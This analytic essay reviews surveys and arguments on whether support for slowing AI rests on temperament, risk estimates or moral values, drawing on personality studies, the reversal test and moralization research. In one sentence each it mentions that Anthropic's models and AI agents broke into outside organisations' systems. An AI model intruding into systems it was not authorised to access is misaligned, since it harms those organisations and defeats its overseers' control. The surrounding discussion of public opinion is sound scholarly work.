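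Andreessen describes a panic, which is a mood that spreads and then passes rather than a temperament. Hanson and daveshap describe tendencies that nearly everyone has, which can't by themselves explain why some people want AI slowed down and others don't. To explain that difference, the claim would have to be that people who want AI slowed are more anxious, gloomier or more averse to change than others, and that they would oppose any powerful technology.

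Opposition could plausibly rest on temperament. People who dislike risk give extra weight to possible losses (a larger w in the rule for favouring a slowdown), so a smaller danger is enough to make them opposed.

### Personality and support for strict limits

The New Zealand Attitudes and Values Study surveys a large random sample of adults every year. In 2018 and 2019, 47,951 people rated their support for "strict regulation limiting the development and use of Artificial Intelligence" from 1 to 7 and filled in a short personality questionnaire. The table shows how many standard deviations higher or lower support was for each standard deviation increase in a trait, among people alike in their other traits and in background, such as age, sex and education.

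| Trait | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness (warmth and concern for others) | +0.058 |
| Openness to experience | −0.050 |
| Neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood) | +0.024 |
| Honesty and humility | +0.022 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.015 |
| Extraversion | −0.002 |

The last two did not pass the researchers' strict test for statistical significance. The results for openness and neuroticism are what the claim predicts, but tiny. Someone among the most anxious 2% would score only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher on support for limits than someone among the calmest 2%. All six traits together explained 1.6% of the variation in support, and adding people's backgrounds raised this to just over 5%.

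Support for strict limits was most strongly linked to agreeableness, so supporters differed from other people slightly more in their concern for others than in their anxiety.

Short questionnaires measure personality imprecisely, which makes its effects look smaller than they are. But even if every effect were twice as large, personality would explain only about 6% of the variation. Bullock and colleagues found a link between perceived risk and support for slowing AI (0.49) that was about twenty times as strong as the link with neuroticism here, although the two surveys asked different questions in different countries.

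The New Zealanders answered before ChatGPT existed, when many of them had probably given AI little thought. *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a more recent online study, which also found that less neurotic people viewed AI's large-scale impact more favourably. More agreeable people did too, although in New Zealand agreeable people were keener on strict limits. Both results can be true, since many people who like AI also want it regulated.

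### Dislike of risk and distrust of technology

Dislike of risk is distinct from anxiety, and *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) measured it directly. In spring 2021 the researchers surveyed 3,524 American adults from an online panel, and 425 students on an online master's programme, most of whom already worked in technology. They compared the influence of general dislike of risk, scepticism about technology, and two values: individualism (how far people should look after themselves) and egalitarianism (how equal groups should be).

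People who disliked risk were *more* supportive of using AI, the opposite of what one would expect if opposition rested on temperament. Earlier research had usually linked dislike of risk to scepticism about new technologies. Perhaps cautious people liked the survey's examples of AI spotting diseases early and preventing car crashes. The analysis compared people who were equally sceptical about technology, so it would miss any effect that caution has by making people more sceptical.

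People who were more sceptical about technology tended to be less supportive of using AI. But O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured scepticism with four statements, and only one, "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies", is clearly about temperament. Another, that new technologies are more about making profits than improving lives, is a belief about companies. A third was that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable". Someone who agrees with that because of what they have read about AI is estimating risk, so it would be circular to explain their view of AI by their scepticism.

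The four influences together mattered much more than personality did in New Zealand. When O'Shaughnessy and colleagues added them, the share of variation explained rose from 8.4% to 20.1% for support for government regulation, and from 9.0% to 23.5% for the view that AI should be "carefully managed". Because they added all four at once, their analysis can't separate the contribution of temperament from that of values.

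The technology workers wanted the same amount of government regulation as the public, and were slightly keener on careful management. Yet they disliked risk less than the public did (by 0.27 standard deviations), were less sceptical about technology (by 0.51), and were far more supportive of using AI (by 1.17 points on a five-point scale). If temperament drove the wish for regulation, they should have wanted less of it. However, the two groups also differed in politics, age and income, which could have hidden some effect of temperament. None of these questions was about how fast AI should develop.

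### The personalities of AI safety researchers

The claim that opposition rests on temperament is often made about people who work on AI safety, not the general public. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey of about 125 researchers who study how to make AI do what people intend. More than 60% supported "pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". The researchers as a group scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, and fewer than 15% were strongly inclined to take risks. Berg and colleagues think this sensitivity to bad outcomes may be part of why people enter the field.

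The same researchers also scored higher on openness, which doesn't fit the idea that they fear anything new. Those who led safety organisations were extremely optimistic by temperament and agreed, for example, that they see the glass as half full. When Berg and colleagues used all their measures of personality and morals to predict who supported a pause, the most useful one was how much a person valued liberty, which is a value rather than a part of temperament.

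This evidence is not very firm. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, and most respondents were under 30. The "general population" data came from an earlier paper and apparently covered only Brazilians, so nationality could explain part of the difference.

A 2018 survey of about 1,500 members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom care about AI risk, compared them with people of the same age and sex and found that the men were *less* neurotic than other men. It also found no clear link between neuroticism and prioritizing long-term dangers such as AI over causes such as global poverty. One of the researchers behind the 2024 survey, posting as cameron b, pointed out that the two surveys were six years apart and had different samples. Those differences may explain the conflicting results, but there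 is little reason to be confident that people who worry about AI are unusually neurotic.

### Enthusiasts who want AI slowed

A reader replied to Hanson that many people who fear superhuman AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, "very much welcome new technologies in general". The reader's point was that few technology enthusiasts would want AI slowed down if opposition to it came from an aversion to technology.

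The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity. Pinker (2026) recounts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that the AI first cures most diseases and ends poverty. Someone who simply disliked technology would be unlikely to expect that much from it.

The claim is even harder to apply to the heads of AI companies. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes recent calls from within Anthropic and OpenAI to coordinate on slowing AI progress, and says that the leaders who warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. Alexander also cites Grace's 2024 survey, in which over half of 1,580 AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 10% or more. It would be strange to attribute the researchers' answers to a fear of new technology, since they develop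 it for a living.

Kate Devlin, a professor of AI and society at King's College London, is a milder example. In *Down with AI doom*, Devlin (2026) describes being a "tech optimist" until it is time to explain AI's dark side to students. Devlin wants people to push back against AI's spread, and objects that they have no say in how companies shape AI and use it on them.

These cases show that not everyone who wants AI slowed opposes powerful technology in general. They don't show that temperament is unimportant among the public, because people who run AI companies or write about AI for a living aren't typical. A person can also love technology and still be a pessimist. Berg and colleagues' survey doesn't show that any of the optimistic leaders in it supported a pause. There were only about 22 of them, and up to 50 of the researchers surveyed didn't support one, so the optimists could all have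 been in that group.

### Why stable temperaments can't explain rising concern

Berg and colleagues note that people's scores on the main personality traits stay fairly consistent throughout their lives. Yet Pew found that Americans' concern about AI rose sharply in the months after ChatGPT's launch. Americans can't have become that much more neurotic in a few months, so something else must have caused the rise.

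Even if news about AI explains why more people became concerned, temperament could still explain who did. The news might have worried anxious people first, without worrying calm people.

Temperament can't be the whole explanation, because the groups most worried about AI have changed. Democrats were the more optimistic party on AI in 2023 but the more concerned one by 2026. The personalities of each party's supporters are unlikely to have changed that much in three years, but politics and news about AI companies could easily explain the reversal.

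In mid-2023 Andreessen described a "full-blown moral panic" about AI. A panic fits the sudden rise in concern better than temperament does, but concern has stayed about as high ever since, which is a long time for a panic to last. Fresh bad news may keep renewing the fear, but then the news needs explaining too.

People who fear an AI catastrophe have also wondered whether their feelings follow a pattern of their own. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) compares talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but repeats. Valentine suggests waiting until 2028 and seriously reconsidering the focus on doom if the situation still feels much the same as in 2025. This test is useful because it considers what AI has done as well as how worried people are.

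### The reversal test

Fear of change might show up as status quo bias, an irrational preference for something because it is how things already are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable power than the other. When offered six combinations of reliability and price, about 60% of each group chose the one they already had, and fewer than 6% chose what the other group had.

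Bostrom and Ord propose detecting this bias by asking people who think it would be bad to increase something whether it would also be bad to decrease it. Those who say yes think the present level is better than anything near it. That would be quite a coincidence, so they should explain why. If they can't, they are probably biased. Bostrom and Ord used the test on people who oppose raising human intelligence but wouldn't want to lower it either.

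On the speed of AI development, people who want a slowdown pass the test easily because they don't want to keep the current speed. The 27% in the AP-NORC poll who thought the pace was about right would need to explain why they prefer the current speed.

A critic could fairly object that the test should be about how capable AI is rather than how fast it develops, because AI that develops slowly stays closer to what people are used to. Someone who doesn't want AI to become much more capable soon, but also wouldn't want to go back to the AI of 2021, is defending something close to the present level and needs a reason for preferring it.

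Risk can be a good reason to prefer AI as it is now. Suppose the next big advance has a 95% chance of bringing a benefit worth 10 and a 5% chance of a disaster that costs 300. Its expected value is 9.5 − 15 = −5.5. Going back to older AI would lose useful tools worth 8. A person can therefore prefer current AI to either change without being biased. If three years of safety research cut the chance of disaster to 2%, the advance would be worth 9.8 − 6 = 3.8, and the same person should then want to go ahead, so the example supports going slowly rather than stopping.

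Uncertainty about the future is not enough reason to slow AI, because the benefits are as open to question as the harms. Bostrom and Ord argue that people find it easier to imagine what could go wrong than what could go right, and that greater intelligence might help humanity deal with other dangers. Both points apply to AI. Someone who wants AI slowed has to think that the likely losses from moving fast are larger than the likely gains, including cures that would arrive sooner.

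Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test might go like this for AI. A fire at a chip factory halves the speed of AI development, and the government adopts a subsidy to restore it. Years later the factory reopens, and if the subsidy continues, AI will develop twice as fast as before the fire. Someone who opposed the subsidy and now wants a limit on speed consistently prefers slower development. But someone who supported the subsidy and now wants to keep AI from speeding up has chosen the familiar pace both times, and may just like what they are used to.

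Clarke (2016) argues that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed another way to answer it. Bostrom and Ord themselves say the test works less well for very large changes, which is a problem for judging a complete pause. They also set aside moral objections that don't depend on consequences, so a person could fail the test and still have a principled reason to oppose AI.

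### Whether a psychological explanation refutes a view

Even if temperament did explain why someone wants AI slowed, that wouldn't show they were wrong. An anxious person who checks the gas twice every night may still be right one night that it is on.

Where a view comes from does matter when there is nothing else to go on. Suppose one in ten new technologies is dangerous, and two people give their opinion of each one:

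| | Anxious person | Calm person |
|---|---|---|
| Warns about dangerous technologies | 90% of the time | 50% of the time |
| Warns about harmless technologies | 60% of the time | 5% of the time |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 14% | 53% |
| Chance of danger after no warning | 3% | 6% |

A calm person's warnings are much more informative than an anxious person's, because they are rarer. But when neither gives a warning, the anxious person's silence is more reassuring. People who dismiss warnings from worriers should, for the same reason, give less weight to reassurance from optimists.

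Knowing a person's temperament helps in judging their opinion only when they give no reasons for it. Once they give an argument, other people can check its facts and logic without knowing anything about their personality. For example, Anthropic's models did get into the systems of outside companies, whether the person who mentions it is anxious or calm.

In his a16z essay, Andreessen accuses people who warn about AI of seeking money or attention. He then accepts that questioning their motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer on their merits, but he goes on to call AI risk a cult. If motives did count, his would too, since a venture capitalist can make a great deal of money from fast progress in AI. Bostrom and Ord likewise note that people accused of status quo bias could accuse the other side of a bias towards novelty.

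The psychologist Steven Pinker says that people who worry about extinction from AI share a "bad epistemic habit" of building long chains of abstract reasoning on doubtful assumptions (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, 2023). This criticism is about how people reason, not how they feel, and anyone can test it by looking for the doubtful step in one of these arguments.

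Pinker made arguments of this kind in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (September 2026). He accepts that AI has real dangers but denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes all-powerful. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander replies that each generation of AI models has been better than the last at almost everything, and reminds Pinker that he doubted in 2023 that AI would "improve exponentially".

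Alexander answers Pinker's forecast by pointing out that AI went on to improve very quickly. This is a much better reply than blaming the forecast on an optimistic temperament, which would be easy to do because Pinker wrote a well-known book in praise of progress. A pessimist who made the same forecast would have been just as wrong.

### What temperament can still explain

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about slowing it down because one of them dislikes risk more. People can reasonably differ in how much risk they will accept for a given benefit, as they do when choosing between a steady job and starting a company. These differences are harder to accommodate with AI because everyone has to live with the same choice.

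Temperament may also affect which risks people notice and what work they choose. If anxious people are more likely to become safety researchers, the field will probably overestimate some dangers, but it may also find some that calmer people would miss. AI companies may likewise attract optimists, who would probably underestimate some dangers and miss others.

Researchers could learn more by following the same people over time. The New Zealand study surveys its participants every year, but up to 2019 it had asked the question about strict limits on AI only once. Asking it again would show whether the people who were most anxious in 2018 are the ones who have since turned against AI. If calm people have turned against it just as often, temperament can't explain the change.

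## Does opposition rest on values?

Values shape much of the opposition to rapid AI development, mostly by determining which effects of AI people count as harms and whose losses they care about. A smaller number of people have a moral conviction against AI, an objection they say would stand whatever the consequences. In one survey, about a quarter of Americans agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits. Even if all of them also think AI is developing too fast, they would be only about two-fifths of the people who think so.

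### Which effects count as harms

Suppose a company replaces 1,000 call-centre workers, who each earned $40,000 a year, with an AI system, and the savings cut ten million customers' bills by $10 each. In the first year, the customers gain $100 million and the workers lose $40 million. Someone who adds up the dollars will approve, but someone who thinks a dollar matters three times as much to a person who has just lost their job will count the loss as $120 million and disapprove. The two can reach different judgements even if they agree on every fact and are equally anxious.

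People who share the same basic values can still disagree in this way. Nelson, in *What Do We Want From AI?*, describes a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman. Over 90% supported freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, and over 80% supported privacy and economic opportunity. Disagreement starts when people apply these values. Nelson points out that hardly anyone opposes fairness, yet people argue fiercely over whether a particular hiring or admissions policy is fair. Nelson also notes that what benefits managers often harms workers.

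Many Americans want the government to keep AI under human control. Some of them probably expect machines to make worse decisions than people do. Others might want a human in charge even if machines made better decisions, because they think people should govern themselves.

In a national survey of 5,200 people in Spain, Lobera, Fernández Rodríguez and Torres-Albero found that people with egalitarian values, people concerned about privacy and people less drawn to innovation were more likely to oppose AI. They also tested whether people opposed AI because it threatened their own livelihoods, in which case those in the weakest economic position should have opposed it most. Explanations of this kind accounted for little or none of the opposition.

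Lobera and colleagues measured opposition by how people assessed AI's benefits and risks, so their result suggests that values influence those assessments. It doesn't show that people would object to a beneficial and harmless AI. Being less drawn to innovation may also partly reflect temperament, and neither this study nor O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' American survey could separate temperament from values.

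Values, unlike temperament, could explain why Democrats have become more worried about AI than Republicans. Both change slowly, but the same values can lead to a new opinion when people start to associate a technology with something else. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues argue in *why smart people make weak arguments* that hostility to big technology companies grew in 2024 and 2025 as many of their chief executives fell in line behind President Trump. A Democrat who cares about equality may have thought of AI as a clever free tool in 2023 and as a source of power for their opponents by 2026.

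### The reasons people give

In *Why (not) use AI?*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people on an online panel about ten possible uses of AI, five that would replace workers and five that would help people look after their health. Each person considered one set of five. For each use, they decided whether it should be developed, then completed one sentence explaining why and another saying when they would take the opposite view.

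Mun and colleagues used a language model to sort the answers, after checking it against 100 answers that people had sorted. Cost-benefit reasons were about results, such as more people getting medical advice. Rule-based reasons treated a use of AI as right or wrong in itself. The remaining answers gave both kinds of reason or were unclear. The table shows six of the uses.

| AI that works as | Should be developed | Cost-benefit reasons | Rule-based reasons |
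|---|---|---|---|
| A primary school teacher | 38% | 64% | 30% |
| A lawyer | 52% | 73% | 22% |
| An interviewer who decides who gets government benefits | 58% | 72% | 20% |
| A telemarketer | 63% | 86% | 11% |
| A source of medical advice | 67% | 80% | 14% |
| An IT support specialist | 83% | 91% | 8% |

People who gave a rule-based reason were about 23 percentage points less likely to want the AI use developed than people whose answers were otherwise similar. But even for the AI teacher, which most people rejected, cost-benefit reasons were twice as common as rule-based ones.

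The rule-based category may also be too broad. Mun and colleagues' examples include "Humans need human interactions in order to learn properly", which is a testable prediction about learning. Another participant wrote that "Having artificial intelligence try and sell you things is immoral", which sounds much more like a moral conviction.

Values didn't always lead people to oppose AI. Fairness came up in 66% of the answers about the benefits interviewer, and people who mentioned fairness were generally more willing to see a use developed. One of them thought an AI interviewer might be less biased than a human.

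About 7% of answers named no condition that would change the person's mind. Roughly 29% of judgments were against development, so even if all the unconditional answers came from opponents, they would account for only about a quarter of the opposition.

### Opponents who say that nothing would change their minds

A larger project found far more moral conviction among opponents. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues report four studies of whether people oppose AI for moral or practical reasons.

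Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues began with American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. Headlines about AI used moral language about as much as headlines about genetically modified food and vaccines, which are well known for attracting moral opposition. The researchers also found surges of moral language after the launches of the image generator DALL-E and of ChatGPT. Headlines can use moral language to praise or condemn AI, so these findings show that AI has become a moral subject but not that readers oppose it.

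They then asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Outright opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, but most of those opposed showed three signs of moral conviction. They said that their view would not depend on the consequences, that a little of the practice was as wrong as a lot, and that it was wrong for everyone, whatever other people thought.

If "most" means more than half of the opponents of each use, opponents with a moral conviction made up 3% to 6% of the public for the least opposed use and 22% to 44% for the most opposed.

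People who objected more to one use of AI also tended to object more to others. A single statistical factor described their answers best, and Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues interpret it as a general moral attitude to AI. People can share this pattern and still consider some uses worse than others. If Ann is more opposed than Bob to AI art, AI lawyers and AI companions, one factor can describe that difference even if both mind the companions most.

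A shared factor could also have causes other than morality. Someone who distrusts AI companies, or who dislikes AI, may give negative answers about every use. In Spain, attitudes to AI and to workplace robots were also correlated (0.65), and Lobera and colleagues suggest that people have come to judge both as one thing, the "intelligent machine".

The last study measured behavior. Some participants from the earlier surveys returned 75 or 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People used AI 42% less for each standard deviation higher they had scored on moral opposition. If that effect compounds, someone who scored two standard deviations higher than another person would use AI about a third as much (0.58 × 0.58 = 0.34).

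This is good evidence that people meant their survey answers, since an attitude measured up to 19 months earlier predicted a choice that required them to give something up. It is weaker evidence that morality caused the choice, because people who morally oppose AI may also expect it to grade badly or have less practice with it.

All four studies concern AI and its uses, not how fast companies should develop it. A teacher might refuse to let AI grade essays but still want faster progress on AI that designs medicines, and someone who uses a chatbot every day might want its makers to slow down.

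Mun and colleagues' much lower figure may come partly from how they asked. They had people finish a sentence such as "this should be developed if", which prompts them to think of a condition. People can easily say no when asked directly whether better consequences would change their view. The two projects also asked about different uses, and 197 people is a small sample.

### How many people think creating AI is wrong

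The University of Wisconsin survey of October 2025 asked about creating AI at all, not about particular uses. Eom and colleagues had people rate several statements on a seven-point scale. "Agree" and "disagree" here include people who only somewhat agreed or disagreed.

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating AI is wrong, regardless of its potential benefits | 26.5% | 24.0% | 49.5% |
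| Humanity should not have the power to create AI | 28.9% | 24.9% | 46.2% |
| Humanity has a moral obligation to take advantage of AI | 26.7% | 29.6% | 43.8% |
| Given its potential benefits, not creating AI would be irresponsible | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.8% |
| AI in science and technology will cross boundaries that should never be crossed | 59.4% | 21.7% | 18.9% |

About as many people thought there was a moral obligation to take advantage of AI as thought it was wrong to create it, so people on both sides have moral feelings about AI.

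In the September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast. If the 26.5% who think creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits all gave that answer, they would make up about 41% of that 64%, and the other three-fifths must have some other reason. Counting only the 13.4% who agreed more firmly than "somewhat" lowers the share to 21%.

This calculation is weakened by combining two polls, because nobody asked the same people both questions and the real overlap is unknown. The Wisconsin sample came from a commercial online panel and AP-NORC's from a probability-based one. The polls were also almost a year apart, and in that time AI agents broke into real organisations' systems. If the share who think creating AI is wrong had risen to 35% by September 2026, the limit would be 55% instead of 41%.

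Some of the 26.5% may also hold their view less firmly than the statement suggests. Only about 19% of the same sample opposed research involving AI, so at least 7% of respondents called creating AI wrong regardless of its benefits but did not oppose such research. They may have been thinking of AI as a tool for medical research, or have agreed with a strongly worded statement to express general unease.

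People who agree with the statement could also still change their minds for reasons other than benefits. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could agree that no benefit would justify creating it, then change their mind if it proved safe. That person's objection is based on a very high risk estimate, not a moral conviction.

People's policy preferences are further evidence that the main reason they oppose the speed of AI development isn't a conviction that creating AI is morally wrong. In Quinnipiac's September poll, slowing down was more popular than halting work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. People with that conviction would presumably prefer the halt, though some might choose a slowdown as the most they could realistically hope for.

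Less absolute moral objections could matter more. At least a third of the Wisconsin sample expected AI to cross boundaries that should never be crossed but did not agree that creating it is wrong regardless of its benefits. These people may want time to decide where the boundaries are. Such an objection can lead someone to favour a slowdown without outweighing every possible benefit. The same is true of the complaints about dishonest or unnatural uses of AI that Eriksson and colleagues recorded.

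### A firm principle about one use

People are likely to hold moral convictions about weapons that choose and kill people without human approval. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI that differed in how much the AI decides by itself and whether it is involved in killing. Respondents also said whether they reject lethal decisions by machines as morally unacceptable.

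Fully autonomous killing had the least support in every country, and people who rejected it on principle were less likely to support it. But this objection only weakly predicted support for military AI in general. The best predictor was how much benefit people saw in AI, followed by how willing they were to see their country use military force.

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps these people think that if AI is dangerous, their own country needs to have it. Someone who reasons this way could rate AI's risks as high and still oppose slowing AI down.

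The nine-country results make it harder to treat moral opposition as one attitude to all AI, because people can firmly reject one use and judge the others by their benefits. Both projects found that a general attitude to AI influences opinions about particular uses. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues consider that attitude moral, while in the nine countries it was a belief about AI's benefits. Moral opposition and doubts about benefits may be hard to separate, because people who think AI is wrong will probably also say it does little good.

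A principle about weapons also doesn't imply a view about how fast AI should develop. A government could ban machines from deciding whom to kill while encouraging rapid progress in every other kind of AI.

### Whether people would really never change their minds

People aren't very good at predicting what would change their minds. Many people objected to in vitro fertilisation on moral grounds before the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978, and many later accepted it after seeing healthy children and happy parents. Someone who says today that nothing could make AI companions acceptable may feel differently when their own widowed parent has one. People can also make the opposite mistake, promising to drop their objection once AI is safe and then finding a new one.

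People who refuse to change their minds may also be expressing distrust. If a researcher asks people to imagine that AI has proved safe and beneficial, some will question the source of the proof. Most Americans have little confidence in AI companies, so many may answer about the AI they expect rather than the one the researcher describes.

Under the rule for favouring a slowdown, distrust can look like moral conviction. Suppose fast development adds an expected harm of 4, and companies promise that it will bring a benefit of 5. Someone who believes the promise won't favour slowing. Someone who gives the benefit only a 50% chance of being real will count it as 2.5 and favour slowing, even with no moral objection. If the companies double their promise to 10 and this person's trust halves in response, the expected benefit is still 2.5, so the person still favours slowing and would seem to a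 pollster not to care about benefits.

This objection applies less to the grading task, because the benefit of using AI there was immediate and didn't depend on a company's promise about the future. But participants could still have doubted that the AI would do the job well.

Another dispute is about how to interpret people's practical arguments. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that moral opponents typically gave practical reasons for their views. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, thinks such people are rationalising. He describes a colleague who complains about AI's use of water, then about its errors, and finally says that the effort of doing the work oneself is the point.

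Kumar and colleagues make a similar charge against intellectuals and artists, whose income and status AI threatens. One of their examples is the claim that chatbots are ruining the environment. They estimate that a year of heavy chatbot use causes about 11 kg of carbon dioxide emissions, compared with the average American's annual total of 14 tonnes. Someone who learns this and still refuses to use a chatbot probably had another reason all along. They take more seriously the worry that the industry's energy use will grow quickly.

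But moving from one argument to another isn't always rationalising. A person can have three reasons for avoiding AI, be argued out of two and still hold the third. The colleague's last reason is also respectable. According to the notes for the podcast episode *The Moral Dilemmas of AI with Michael Inzlicht*, Inzlicht himself co-wrote a paper arguing that AI could take away what makes thinking and writing worthwhile by removing the effort.

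Kumar and colleagues say that finding a motive for an argument doesn't refute it. They then test the moral objection that AI companies stole the work of writers and artists to train their systems. They imagine an equally capable AI that learned nothing from anyone's work but would compete with artists in the same way. An artist who would object just as strongly to this AI is really objecting to the competition.

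An artist who wouldn't mind that imaginary system still objects on moral grounds to how companies trained the real ones. But if licence fees would satisfy the artist, the objection isn't one that holds against AI regardless of its consequences. Many moral complaints about AI may be similar, in that fair treatment of the people who were wronged would resolve them but no amount of benefit to others would.

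### When moral opposition is reasonable

In Heterodox Academy's announcement of a talk, *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Inzlicht argues that moralizing about AI makes people "ignore evidence, forgo benefits, and treat an empirical question as a settled verdict".

The grading task supports the part about forgoing benefits. The part about ignoring evidence goes beyond what the studies found, because saying that imaginary evidence wouldn't change your mind is different from ignoring real evidence. Some of the questions also aren't empirical. A trial could show that an AI judge makes fewer mistakes than human judges, but not whether a defendant has a right to a human judge.

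Inzlicht thinks people should moralize as little as possible and, when they do, should adjust their moral views to evidence about consequences. He accepts that some strict moral rules are necessary but warns that they can easily mislead people. For example, someone who condemns homosexuality on principle won't change their mind when shown evidence that it harms nobody.

That is a real danger, but firmness can also protect people from bad arguments. Someone in 1800 who opposed slavery regardless of its profits had the kind of conviction that Inzlicht distrusts, and was right. Some principles deserve that much loyalty more than others. "A machine should never decide to kill someone" is easier to defend than "nobody should ever create AI", which would also rule out software that finds tumours.

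Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable and asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralization works. Inzlicht stresses in an introduction to the essay that the people who moralize AI are a minority, however loud.

Oldemburgo de Mello is also less keen than Inzlicht to see people give up their moral objections, and wants objectors to take part in decisions about AI. People with extreme political views often know the most about politics, and strong moral feelings about AI might likewise motivate people to learn about it. AI companies have plenty of money and lobbyists, while their moral critics have little power, so officials can easily dismiss critics who get their facts wrong.

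In *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), Oldemburgo de Mello argued that keeping AI's fiercest critics in the discussion is harder than getting companies to build AI responsibly. A reader objected that the studies never compared the two, and that persuading companies to put responsibility ahead of profit might well be harder. Oldemburgo de Mello replied that companies have little choice but to comply once good rules exist, and that writing good rules requires critics who ask the right questions.

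The reader was right that the studies measured public attitudes, not company behaviour. The reply also assumes that governments will pass the rules, which companies can lobby against.

Another reader suggested that people turn to moral language because others keep answering a narrower question than the one they asked. The reader said that when the Pope raised moral concerns about AI, an investor replied that government was the real danger and an economist treated the Pope's intervention as a bid for status. If that happens often, some moral opponents may have stopped offering practical arguments because nobody engaged with the ones they made.

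Most of this debate is about whether people should use AI, not how quickly companies should develop it. One principled argument for slower development is that companies have no right to impose a serious risk on people who haven't agreed to it, even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. Kate Devlin makes a similar complaint, that people have no say in how companies shape AI and use it on them.

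Someone with this objection needs to think that AI carries some risk, but doesn't need to think the risk is especially high. They could accept the present pace if the public had voted for it, and still object to a slower, safer pace that the companies had chosen themselves.
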